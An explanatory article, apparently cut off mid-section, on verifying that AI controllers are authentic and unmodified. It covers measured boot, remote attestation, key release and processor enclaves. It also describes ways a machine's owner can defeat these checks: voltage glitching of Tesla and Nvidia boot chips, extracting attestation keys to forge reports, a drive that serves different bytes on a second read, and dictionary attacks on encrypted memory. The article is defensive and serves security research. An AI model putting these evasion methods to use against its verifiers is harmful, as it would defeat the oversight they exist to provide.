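# Tamper-Evident Sensors and Secure Enclaves for Verifying AI Controllers

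## What it means for an AI controller to be authentic and unmodified

An AI controller is the computer, software and trained model that together direct a machine or service, such as the unit that steers a warehouse vehicle or the server that sorts a hospital's scans. The controller is authentic if it is the device that someone approved, and unmodified if its hardware, its programs and the numbers that make up its model are still the approved ones. A company that built its own controller and keeps it in a locked room can check both fairly easily. Checking is harder when one party holds the controller and another has to rely on it. Security engineers call the holder the prover, because it makes a claim about the device, and the party that checks the claim the verifier. The verifier could be a regulator, a customer, a rival government, or a developer whose model runs on someone else's premises.

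Engineers have proposed several kinds of hardware to help verify AI controllers. Some chips sign reports about the software they have started. Others contain enclaves, where code runs in hardware-enforced isolation from the rest of the machine. Outside the chip, sensors monitor the device as it runs, seals show whether somebody has opened the case, and some enclosures erase their keys when somebody tries to open them.

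Suppose an inspector approves a machine and leaves it with its owner for six months. Four pieces of software and data determine what the machine does. The boot loader, the first program the processor reads from storage, starts the operating system. The operating system starts an inference program, which turns inputs into outputs using a file of weights, the numbers set by training. The most obvious way for the owner to change the machine's behaviour is to swap the weights file. The owner could also leave the weights alone and add a few lines to the inference program that replace chosen answers, or alter the operating system so that it gives the inference program one weights file and shows an auditor another.

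Real controllers have more parts than these. Microsoft's guide *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* includes agent definitions, tool descriptions and the indexes a model searches among the things that shape an AI system's behaviour. If the inspected machine reads its standing instructions from a settings file, that file is part of the controller too. If the inspector leaves it out, the owner can change the machine's instructions after it has been approved.

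### Four separate questions

A verifier who contacts the machine in, say, the third month could want to know any of the following:

1. Is the device genuine? Whatever replies over the network might be a software imitation, or a different unit of the same make.
2. Did it start the approved software? A genuine device may start from altered files as readily as from the approved ones.
3. Is it still running that software? An intruder might change the program in memory weeks after a clean start and leave every file on the disk intact.
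4. Did the answer come from this device? The owner could keep the approved machine switched on in a cupboard, let it pass every check, and serve users from another machine with another model.

Whether the device is genuine, which software it started, whether an output came from it, and whether the software has since changed are largely separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. A key certified by the manufacturer is evidence that the device is genuine, and a record made at start-up is evidence of which software it started. To tie an output to the device, the approved program has to sign it with a key that never leaves the machine. It is harder to show that the software hasn't changed since start-up. Microsoft recommends granting access to weights and credentials only for a limited time, and renewing it only if new evidence still matches what was approved. This is sound, but if the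 fresh evidence is only another copy of the start-up record, a change made purely in memory will not stop the renewal.

The four questions do not cover whether the approved model is safe. A successful check shows that the file in use is the one the inspector approved, with any faults it had then, including hidden behaviour that testing missed. Microsoft separates attestation, which concerns the environment a model runs in, from provenance, the record of where the model came from and how it was built, because an approved environment can load a poisoned model. An unmodified model's behaviour can also change. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in a document or message, while its weights file stays the same.

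### Hashes, signatures and certificates

The simplest check, asking the machine for a list of its own files, fails because an altered machine can send back the approved list. Solving this problem takes three cryptographic tools and one piece of hardware.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line settings file or 16 gigabytes of weights. The same input always gives the same output, and flipping one bit of the input unpredictably changes about half of the output bits. Some files must share a hash, because there are far more possible files than 256-bit strings. But nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches a given hash, and trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The hash therefore serves as a fingerprint, which engineers in this field call a measurement.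 The inspector records the measurements of the four approved parts, and the verifier later compares new ones against them. The comparison can't show how much a part has changed, because one rounded weight and a wholly different model both produce a mismatch. A legitimate security patch also produces a mismatch until the verifier adds its measurement to the list.

A hash identifies a file but does not show who computed it. Digital signatures supply that information. The signer generates two linked numbers, a private key *sk*, which it keeps secret, and a public key *pk*, which it shares. It computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) from a message *m*, and anyone with the public key can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which accepts or rejects. In practice the signer usually signs the hash of the message, which is shorter. Without *sk*, producing an acceptable signature on a new message should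 be infeasible. An accepted signature therefore shows that something with *sk* signed exactly this message. It does not show whether a thief also has a copy of *sk*, or when the message was signed. To rule out old reports, the verifier sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in what it signs, which is one step of remote attestation.

The verifier also has to know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. A chipmaker typically keeps one root key under heavy guard, uses it to certify the key for a product line, and uses that key to certify the one inside each chip. The verifier then needs only the chipmaker's root public key, from a source it trusts, to check the signatures down to the inspected machine. If a key leaks, the chipmaker can revoke its certificate, but this protects only verifiers that fetch the updated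 list of revoked certificates.

This chain of checks has to begin with something the owner cannot replace. If the boot loader measures the operating system before starting it, something must first measure the boot loader. Chipmakers therefore fix the first code permanently in the chip, alongside a secret that ordinary software cannot read. Together they form the root of trust. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a secret key in isolated memory, which the device uses to sign a measurement so that a distant party can tell it is authentic. If the built-in code has a flaw, or somebody extracts the secret, later signatures will still verify but will no longer be evidence that the measurements are authentic.

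The mathematics behind digital signatures has also recently become less certain. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms that should withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the agency's text, which refers to discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They did not name any algorithm, and they said that the post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

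Cryptographers tried to work out the rest from the advisory. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) was less sure, since the agency's earlier guidance had already specified a larger curve and long RSA keys, with or without a new attack. Later New York Times reporting, relayed in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), does point to elliptic curves.

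Anyone who could compute a private key from its public key could forge an AI controller's reports, or approve false firmware for it, without touching the machine. Intel's enclave reports, for example, have carried signatures based on a 256-bit elliptic curve. The SHA-256 fingerprint of the weights file would stay sound, because SHA-256 does not depend on elliptic curves, but the signature over it would become worthless. Repair may be slow, because nobody can easily replace a verification key that the factory fixed in silicon. In *Post-quantum cryptography* (Stevens, 2026), executives at Dell, which sells the hardware, call for protecting the root of trust before attackers can forge firmware signatures. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) quotes the NSA's advice that operators record which algorithms each system uses for signatures and certificates, which an inspector could do on the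 first day. *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that the industry body behind trusted platform modules, separate security chips that store measurements and sign reports, had issued guidance on checking whether they are quantum-safe.

### Three adversaries

How much protection these tools give depends on who wants to alter the machine. A remote intruder can reach it only over the network, through a software flaw or a stolen password. The intruder can work from anywhere and try the same flaw on thousands of machines in an afternoon, but normally cannot read the secret in the chip, and the machine's owner wants the intruder removed. If the intruder changes a measured file, its measurement at the next start will not match the expected value.

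An administrator controls the operating system, which on an ordinary computer is enough to read and rewrite the memory of every program. The administrator can therefore copy the model's weights, or change them after the start-up checks have passed. Enclaves exist largely to prevent this. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this keeps data and code intact even when the operating system is compromised. Large models do most of their arithmetic on a separate accelerator, such as a GPU, so the protection must also cover that chip and the path to it. Microsoft warns that an unprotected path can let someone read or modify the decrypted weights. The accelerator's driver software also becomes part of the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware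 and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

An owner with tools, six months and no supervision has all the administrator's powers and can also open the case, probe the wiring between processor and memory, disturb the power supply to cause errors in the chip, or send the chip to a laboratory to look for the secret stored in its silicon.

Verification is hardest when the controller's owner is the adversary, because the evidence comes from a device the owner holds. The verifier can trust a signed report only if the owner cannot read a secret stored in that device. The owner can buy identical units and destroy several while learning how to extract the secret, since only the last attempt has to succeed. Software fixes are much less useful when the owner decides whether to install them. A missing report also proves little, since a deliberate disconnection looks the same as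 a network fault.

A single successful attack can also defeat the checks permanently. Suppose the owner extracts the attestation key, which the chip uses to sign its reports. An ordinary computer with a copy of that key can now sign statements that it is the genuine device, that it started the approved software, that it is still running that software, and that a given answer is its own. All four checks pass, and the inspector who returns in the sixth month may find the original machine reassembled with nothing out of order.

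Physical attacks take skill and usually target one machine at a time, so a hospital worried about criminals should probably spend its money on stopping remote intruders first. Physical access becomes the main concern when the machine's owner is the party whose claim needs checking.

### Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant, tamper-responsive

Cryptography alone cannot settle the owner's case, so designers add physical protection. Tamper-evident hardware keeps a trace of interference that an inspector can find afterwards, such as a torn seal or a cracked coating, but it does not prevent the interference. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference slow and expensive, for instance by encasing the chips in hard resin, and its strength depends on how much time, equipment and money an attacker needs. Tamper-responsive hardware uses sensors to detect interference and reacts to it, usually by erasing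 keys.

Seals, resin and key erasure differ in practice mostly in timing. If the owner of an inspected machine opens it in the second month and it has only a good seal, the inspector learns of this at the sixth-month visit and has four months of outputs to doubt. Resin might lengthen the work of opening it from an evening to several weeks, which helps if the inspector visits often but hardly at all if visits are six months apart. If the machine erases its attestation key as the case opens, it can sign no further reports, and the verifier notices at the next request. The verifier still cannot tell an attack from an accident, because a knock or a failing battery might also trigger the erasure. If the owner gets past the sensors, the verifier is no better off than without them, unless there is also a seal. A careful design would combine all three.

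Some writers also use "tamper-proof", which is best read as a goal rather than an established property. RAND repeats a claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, but its source is Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets for clients. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, call for a "tamper-proof" module to hold model weights but then describe it with the weaker term "tamper-resistant".

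### From recommendation to product

Enclaves and attestation predate the current interest in AI. Brundage and colleagues, a large group from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, made an early and influential case for using them in machine learning. Their report, which grew out of a workshop in April 2019, addressed the general problem that outsiders cannot check AI developers' promises about safety, security and privacy. One of its ten recommendations was that industry and academia jointly develop security features for AI accelerators, or at least agree on good practice for using existing secure hardware.

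At the time, enclaves were available only on standard, general-purpose hardware, while developers were moving their largest models to specialised chips. Brundage and colleagues cite early results that were encouraging on a small scale. Training ResNet-32, a small image-recognition network, inside a processor enclave took 12.9 minutes per pass through the data and reached a final accuracy of 90.8%, compared with 12.3 minutes and 92.4% outside it. Results from a network that small are a poor guide to models that fill whole racks of accelerators. Cost was the larger obstacle, because each new chip design would need its own security work, and a chip with a short life and a small production run has few sales over which to spread the expense. The report also acknowledged that researchers had already broken some of the assumptions behind existing enclaves. Brundage and colleagues hoped for a guarantee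 that a model would never leave a particular chip.

Part of this has since happened. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, has built an enclave mode into its data-centre GPUs since the H100, announced in 2022, and customers can now buy or rent them. Physical protection has advanced more slowly. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) still listed anti-tamper hardware as an unsolved problem. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. Running key components inside enclaves ranked fourth in importance, and the protected module for weights ranked eighth.

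## How a chip reports the software it has started

A computer starts in stages, each of which loads the next. In secure boot, each stage verifies the next before running it and halts if the check fails. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next, stores the hash where later software cannot overwrite it, and then runs the next stage regardless of the hash. Safari Books Online's *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes* uses an older name for measured boot, authenticated boot, and explains that the machine can end up in any state, but the record will identify that state.

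Secure boot usually relies on signatures. The chip holds the vendor's public key, or a hash of it, and each stage accepts any component with a valid signature. PCs and servers add lists of exceptions. According to NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the common PC version keeps a deny list of certificates and hashes, and vendors or system owners can store the hash of a program that no certificate authority was able to sign.

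Secure boot helps an owner keep an intruder's software off the machine, but it is less useful to a distant verifier. A vendor may have signed many versions of an operating system, and secure boot will start any of them that isn't on the deny list. The check also happens inside the machine, where the verifier cannot see it, and on many PCs the owner can add certificates or switch the check off. Measured boot produces a record that the machine can send to someone else, though it doesn't block any software. The two are compatible, and the network equipment maker Juniper suggests that using both may be a good idea.

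### Chaining the measurements

A trusted platform module keeps the record in a few special registers. As Juniper explains, software cannot write to them directly, and only a hardware reset clears them. Software can only "extend" a register, which means hashing a new value into whatever the register already holds:

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(componentᵢ))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the sign ‖ joins two values end to end, and M₀ is the register's starting value, normally all zeros. The chain for the inspected machine and its four parts is as follows.

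| Step | Component | What measures it | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boot loader | Code built into the chip | M₁ = H(M₀ ‖ H(boot loader)) |
| 2 | Operating system | Boot loader | M₂ = H(M₁ ‖ H(operating system)) |
| 3 | Inference program | Operating system | M₃ = H(M₂ ‖ H(inference program)) |
| 4 | Weights file | Inference program | M₄ = H(M₃ ‖ H(weights)) |

Suppose the owner flips one bit in one of the weights. M₁, M₂ and M₃ stay the same, but the hash of the weights file changes, and so M₄ no longer matches the value the inspector wrote down. The owner cannot restore the approved M₄ by extending the register again, because that would require finding an input that hashes to it. Flipping a bit in the boot loader would change M₁ and every later value. Loading the same components in a different order would also change the final value.

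M₄ alone shows that something differs but not what, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual hashes. The log needs no separate protection because the verifier can replay it through the formula and check whether the result matches the register. In the example, the first three entries match the inspector's list and the fourth doesn't, so the change is in the weights.

The chain works because each stage measures the next one before handing over control. An altered operating system could record the hash of the approved inference program and then start a different one, so the later entries in its log would be unreliable. But the boot loader has already recorded the altered operating system, and nothing can remove that entry. The root of trust is the only stage that goes unmeasured, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's assurance about it.

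Ordinary boot software stops measuring before the fourth row of the table. U-Boot, a boot loader for embedded devices, measures the Linux system image, the initial file system and the arguments for starting Linux by default, according to its *Measured Boot*. GNU GRUB, which starts many Linux servers, records every command it executes and every file it loads. Neither measures a model that a program opens after Linux has started. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a blog post from a company that sells enclave software, points out that the usual enclave report also covers only what the hardware measured at launch. Whoever builds the AI controller therefore has to make the operating system and the inference program measure what they load.

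### Remote attestation, step by step

The record then has to reach the verifier over a network that the owner may control. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines standard names for the parties to this exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it as RFC 9334. The document applies to any make of chip.

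The Attester is the prover, the device that reports on itself. The Verifier evaluates the report, and the Relying Party acts on the result. An Endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign properly, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the measurements that count as acceptable. One organisation can fill several of these roles. One of the document's use cases is dangerous equipment, such as a chemical plant or a power grid, that accepts commands only from a controller that has passed attestation. If the inspected machine ran a chemical plant, it would be the Attester. The inspector's server would be the Verifier, the plant's valves and pumps the Relying Party, and the chipmaker the Endorser. The inspector, who recorded the approved hashes on the first day, would be the Reference Value Provider.

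The exchange has five steps:

1. The Verifier picks an unpredictable random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine.
2. The chip puts the nonce and the register's value into a report and signs it: *s* = Sign(*sk*, nonce ‖ M₄). The machine sends back the report, the signature, the log and the chip's certificate.
3. The Verifier checks the chain of certificates and the signature, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
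4. It replays the log and compares each measurement with the reference values.
5. It issues a result, and the Relying Party decides what to allow.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces the checking to a valid signature, a matching measurement and a fresh nonce. Each establishes a little less than it seems to.

The signature and certificates show that a genuine chip of a certain make produced the report, but any other unit of that make would pass too. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The company needs a list of its own devices' keys. Likewise, the inspector should record the particular machine's public key before leaving the machine.

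The nonce shows when the report was signed, but not when the software was measured. A machine that started in January can sign its January measurements in March with a March nonce. Birkholz and colleagues describe two other ways to date a report. One is a signed timestamp, which requires a clock that the owner cannot set, and many enclaves have no such clock. The other is an identifier that a central service broadcasts to all machines and replaces at intervals. Each machine includes the current identifier in its report, so the Verifier does not have to store a separate nonce for each of thousands of machines.

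A report also does not show who delivered it, so an owner could present one machine's report as another's. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution. The enclave generates a new key pair each time it starts and includes the public key in the signed report. A user who encrypts messages with that key knows that only the measured software can read them.

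The last step, the decision, can happen in two ways, which Birkholz and colleagues compare to a passport and a background check. In the passport model, the machine obtains a signed result from the Verifier and shows it to any Relying Party that asks. In the background-check model, the machine gives its report to the Relying Party, which forwards it to the Verifier. The passport model suits simple equipment that cannot always reach the Verifier, but the signed result can go out of date. The background-check model gives a current answer but fails whenever the Verifier is offline.

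Either way, someone has to act on the result. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that develops standards for security hardware, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a verifier has no effect on security if it only files reports that nobody reads. The group also notes that an AI supercomputer of several hundred racks has almost no spare parts, and that acting on one false alarm can take hardware worth millions out of use. Operators will probably start overriding failed checks unless nearly all failures are real.

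### From a hash to a known program

A matching measurement gives little information about what the approved program does. People can read and judge source code, but the machine runs compiled code, and compiling the same source twice often produces two different files. Compilers insert dates and folder names, and a newer compiler may arrange the instructions differently. So if a developer publishes source code and a hash, an outsider normally cannot tell whether the hash came from that source.

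A reproducible build removes these differences. The developer fixes the version of every tool and strips out dates and paths, so that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. Without a reproducible build, as Trask and colleagues put it, a user can see that an enclave is running some fixed software but not which software. The inspector doesn't have to compile the program personally, because any honest outsider who rebuilds it and gets a different hash can expose a substitution by publishing the result.

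The same paper reports a pilot that fell short of this standard. Trask and colleagues, many of them at Google, tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model on secret safety questions inside an enclave on Google's cloud. This hid the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators. The enclave's operating system has public source code, and outside parties have validated the process that builds it. But nobody outside Google can reproduce an individual build, because the process takes private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report, and some of the code that ran the model remained closed. The evaluating institute knew about the closed code and accepted the set-up. That seems reasonable if the concern is test questions leaking into training data by accident. The set-up would give much less assurance to an evaluator who distrusted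 Google, because Google supplied the model, the cloud, the operating system and the verification.

Every machine of this kind runs some closed software, including the processor's microcode (low-level instructions that control how it carries out a program) and the firmware of a small secure processor that manages keys and signs reports. Outsiders cannot rebuild either. Trask and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, because the user already trusts AMD or Intel for the root of trust. The chip derives its signing key partly from the firmware's version, so a machine cannot report a newer version than it has, and a verifier can refuse anything too old. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot prepare a special version for one victim. These protections work against the operator but do not help a government that suspects the chipmaker.

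When nobody can rebuild the software, the Trusted Computing Group suggests tying its hash to either a single respected audit that all customers rely on or a public repository with a transparency log, which is a list that its keeper can add to but not quietly edit. Such a log stops an operator from deploying a malicious version and later hiding that it existed, but it does not guarantee that anyone has examined the software.

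Model weights have no source code in this sense. Retraining a large model to check whether it produces the same file would cost as much as the original training, and small differences in the order of arithmetic would probably change the file anyway. Showing where the weights came from therefore requires other evidence.

### Measuring a large weights file

A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes. A machine that can read and hash 2 gigabytes per second takes 70 seconds to hash the whole file. That delay is fine for a server that restarts twice a year, but too long for a vehicle that has to be ready soon after someone turns the key. Extra processor cores do not help, because SHA-256 has to finish each piece of the file before it can start on the next.

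A hash tree avoids this problem. The developer cuts the file into blocks, say 35,000 blocks of 4 megabytes, and hashes each one. The developer then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this for 16 rounds until one value, the root, is left. The root serves as the measurement of the entire file, since a change to any bit changes its block's hash and every hash above it. Eight cores that each hash 2 gigabytes per second could check the file in about 9 seconds, if the storage can deliver data that fast. The machine can also check a single block without reading the rest. It needs only the 16 neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root, or 512 bytes, so it can start work and verify each block as it loads.

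Spot checks also become possible. If the owner has altered 5% of the blocks, a check of 100 randomly chosen blocks will find at least one altered block more than 99% of the time. If the owner has altered only one block, the same check will find it about once in 350 attempts. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a different model, but the machine has to check every block it uses to detect a small, deliberate edit reliably.

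Large models usually come as dozens of files, along with settings and standing instructions. The developer can cover all of these with a signed manifest, a short list of each file's name, length and hash. The machine measures the manifest, and the inference program checks every file against it. Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, found a similar signed table of contents, which includes file hashes, for the start-up software on Tesla's driver-assistance computer. A manifest makes updates easy, because a verifier who trusts the signer can accept a new list without learning every hash in advance. But an old manifest's signature stays valid, so the list needs a version number, and the machine has to refuse versions below a set minimum.

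An owner who has tampered with the drive can defeat all of these methods if the inference program hashes the file on the disk and then reads it again to load it. The drive can return the approved bytes for the first read and different bytes for the second. To prevent this, the program should copy the file into protected memory, hash that copy and use only it.

### Releasing keys only to approved software

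Attestation can also control access to the weights. The developer can encrypt them and release the decryption key only after a valid report. In one use case in RFC 9334, a manufacturer's server checks the device and then releases either the model or the key to a copy already stored on the device.

Confidential AI describes a version in which the developer gives the customer the model's weights in an encrypted file and leaves the key with a key broker, a program that runs in its own enclave. The developer also gives the broker a policy that names the exact program allowed to use the model. When that program starts on the customer's machine, it sends the broker a report. If the report satisfies the policy, the broker sends the key, and the program decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read. The broker does not send the key to a different program or to the same program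 with different start-up settings.

The main difficulty was that the hardware measures only what is there at launch. Several programs can share one of the company's protected machines, so all of them had identical reports, and any of them could have asked for another's key. The company had to give each program its own identity that the broker could check.

Key release enforces the attestation check, because a machine that fails it has only an unreadable file. But a broker that refuses a key today does not erase one it released yesterday. The owner can also run another model on the same machine, unless a Relying Party requires a report before it accepts any output. The scheme also fails if someone breaks the hardware that guards the key. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), which describes the design of Confidential AI's system, assumes that whoever houses the machine will not attack it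 physically. That assumption may be reasonable for a cloud company with a reputation to lose, but it is not for an owner with tools and six months to use them.

### Defeating secure boot with a drop in voltage

During secure boot, the processor checks whether a signature or hash is correct, then either continues or halts. It does this reliably only while its supply voltage stays within certain limits. In voltage fault injection, also called glitching, an attacker with physical access to the device makes the voltage dip for an instant, which can cause the processor to skip an instruction or misread a value. If the error affects the check, the processor starts software it should have refused, even though the attacker hasn't broken the cryptography.

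Engineers have known about voltage glitching since the early 2000s. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) used it to bypass all the boot security on Nvidia's Tegra X2 chip, which is used in Tesla's driver-assistance system and in Mercedes-Benz entertainment systems. They also extracted decryption keys that the chip used later in its start-up.

By then Tesla had moved to a chip of its own. In December 2023 researchers from the Technical University (TU) of Berlin, where most of the 2021 team also worked, showed that this chip had the same weakness. CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the abstract of their talk at the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reports that they gained full control of the operating system and could extract any code and user data. They also obtained a key, unique to each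 computer, that the car uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers.

The abstract does not give the price of the equipment, but The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*, citing the broadcaster rbb, put the tools at a few hundred euros and reported that the team bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer. The labour was a greater obstacle than the price. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) describes several months of adjusting the equipment, followed by laborious analysis of the extracted files, some of which were still unreadable because of further encryption. Keysight sells equipment for such tests, so it has an interest in concluding that any professional laboratory could easily repeat the work with commercial tools. But its surprise that the chip had no protection against fault injection seems fair.

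Kühnapfel and colleagues, who include members of the 2023 team, reported that mostly the same attack worked on Tesla's next computer, Hardware 4, and that they had met "no new mitigations". On the one chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one every six seconds at roughly 33 attempts per second. They could also get the key that protects the weights. Tesla's servers send the weights encrypted, with a key that only the car's chip should be able to unwrap, but the unwrapped key passes through memory that the researchers could read. The chip's deepest root key appeared to be safe. The researchers advise designers to keep keys in hardware slots that the chip's encryption circuits can use but software cannot read.

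Measured boot might have revealed the attack. If the fault only makes the chip ignore a failed comparison, the chip may still record the hash of what it loaded, and a remote verifier would see the mismatch. Making a failed comparison pass takes one error, but forcing the approved 256-bit value into a register would take a very improbable combination of errors. This protection fails if the attacker gains control of the first code that does the measuring. As Birkholz and colleagues note, a trusted platform module does not inspect anything itself and depends on other components to send it values. The attacker's code could send it the four approved hashes and then run something else, and the resulting report would pass every check. The attack on Hardware 4 reached about this deep, since it made the chip accept a replacement for the root certificate on which all later signatures depend.

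Chip designers can add a sensor that detects the dip and forces a reset. They can also have the processor repeat the comparison at unpredictable moments, or represent "approved" as a long pattern of bits that a single error is unlikely to produce. These defences increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, perhaps greatly, but they must be built in at the factory, so owners cannot add them to older chips. Nor can anyone correct errors in a chip's built-in code after manufacture. CCC's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, the abstract of a later congress talk, describes a flaw in the permanent start-up code of every Tegra X2, including those in Tesla's older driver-assistance computers. An attacker can exploit it through the chip's USB recovery mode, and Nvidia cannot patch it.

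## Processor enclaves and attacks on their encrypted memory

Enclaves protect a running program from the machine's administrator, which secure boot and measured boot cannot do once the machine has started. The processor tracks which memory belongs to the enclave and stops any other program, including the operating system, from changing it. If the operating system tries to read that memory, it gets an error or scrambled data.

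Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves let different parties run the chip, secure it, and control the data. For example, a cloud company might run a chip that Intel secures, while a third party controls the data. On the inspected machine, the owner would run the chip, but the inspector and the model's developer could agree on what the enclave contains. The owner could still switch the enclave off, since enclaves do not guarantee that a program will keep running.

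*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with a computation, from confidentiality, meaning that nobody can see it. A developer who lends out a model wants confidentiality for the weights. An inspector mainly wants integrity, to be sure that an output comes from the approved program, but in practice needs confidentiality too. On Intel's designs the attestation key passes through the same encrypted memory as everything else, so an attacker who can read that memory but not change it may still be able to steal the key and forge evidence of integrity.

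### The main designs

The designs differ in how much software they isolate and which attackers they are meant to resist. Most now protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical computer, and on ordinary hardware it can read all of their memory.

| Design | Unit protected | Trusted computing base | Stated threat model |
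|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX on PCs | Part of one program | Processor, Intel's report-signing enclaves, the enclave's own code | Hostile operating system, and tampering with the memory modules |
| Intel SGX on servers | Part of one program | As on PCs | Hostile operating system; excludes tampering with the memory modules |
| Intel TDX | Virtual machine | Processor, an Intel firmware module, Intel's report-signing enclaves, all software in the virtual machine | Hostile hypervisor; excludes tampering with the memory modules |
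| AMD SEV-SNP | Virtual machine | Processor, its built-in secure processor and firmware, all software in the virtual machine | Hostile hypervisor; excludes physical attacks on the running machine |
| Arm TrustZone | One "secure world" beside the ordinary operating system | Chip, secure-world firmware and operating system | Hostile ordinary operating system; physical protection depends on the chip's maker |
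| Arm CCA | Virtual machine | Chip, its monitor firmware, all software in the virtual machine | Hostile hypervisor; physical protection depends largely on the chip's maker |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Virtual machine split off from a customer's rented one | Amazon's hardware, hypervisor and data centres, all software in the enclave | Intruders and administrators on the customer's side; Amazon is trusted |

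SGX has the smallest trusted computing base because even the operating system stays outside the enclave. However, a programmer has to divide each application into a protected and an unprotected part, which is awkward for a large model with its drivers and libraries. With TDX or SEV-SNP, the inspected machine's operating system, inference program and weights could all move into one protected virtual machine with few changes, but any flaw in that operating system would then be inside the enclave.

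*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, in which a small secure processor on the same chip generates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine and keeps it from the hypervisor. Encryption alone would still let the hypervisor swap one encrypted page for another, so AMD added a table that records which virtual machine owns each 4-kilobyte page of physical memory and the address that machine uses for it. The processor checks this table whenever a virtual machine uses its private memory. If the hypervisor has substituted a different page, the check fails and the virtual machine gets an error, after which it should shut down.

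This table defends well against malicious software, but it assumes that each physical address leads to one place in the memory modules and that a value written there stays until the processor replaces it. The processor cannot easily confirm either assumption, because the modules are separate parts on the other side of a circuit board.

Arm's older TrustZone, common in phones, gives all trusted programs one shared secure world, while its newer CCA protects individual virtual machines. CCA hardware is still hard to buy. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) found no production hardware to test in September, so he used an emulator. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves require trust in Amazon, which makes the hypervisor, houses the machines and signs the attestation reports. The design can protect a customer from its own staff, but it gives an outside verifier little evidence that Amazon itself has not interfered.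 Nitro Enclaves also run only in Amazon's cloud, so the owner of the inspected machine could not install them on the premises.

### Why encrypted memory repeats itself

Current Intel and AMD servers encrypt an enclave's memory with AES, a standard cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time, in a mode called XTS:

C = E_k1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the original block, C is the encrypted block, and E_k1 is AES encryption with the secret key k1. The symbol ⊕ means bitwise XOR, which gives 1 where two blocks differ and 0 elsewhere. T, the tweak, is a value the processor computes from the block's address with a second secret key. Because of the tweak, the same data encrypts differently at different addresses, and an encrypted block copied to another address decrypts to nonsense.

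Nothing in the formula changes with time. Suppose a controller stores each decision at a fixed address, with 0011 meaning "approve" and 0110 meaning "refuse". To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses a made-up cipher on blocks of four bits. T is 0101 at address 1 and 1100 at address 2.

| Write | Address | P | P ⊕ T | After E_k1 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0011 (approve) | 0110 | 1010 | 1111 |
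| 2 | 1 | 0110 (refuse) | 0011 | 0001 | 0100 |
| 3 | 1 | 0011 (approve) | 0110 | 1010 | 1111 |
| 4 | 2 | 0011 (approve) | 1111 | 1001 | 0101 |

Someone who watches address 1 sees 1111, 0100, 1111 and can tell, without any key, that the first and third decisions were the same and the second was different. If the observer also submitted the first request and knows it was approved, they can read 1111 at that address as "approve" from then on. With enough known cases, the observer can build a dictionary for translating encrypted blocks back into data.

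A real block has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so a dictionary is practical only when a program uses only a few of them. Model weights are a poor target because each block holds eight two-byte weights, and a different set of weights would seldom put the same eight at the same address. Flags, counters and the intermediate values in a signature calculation are much better targets.

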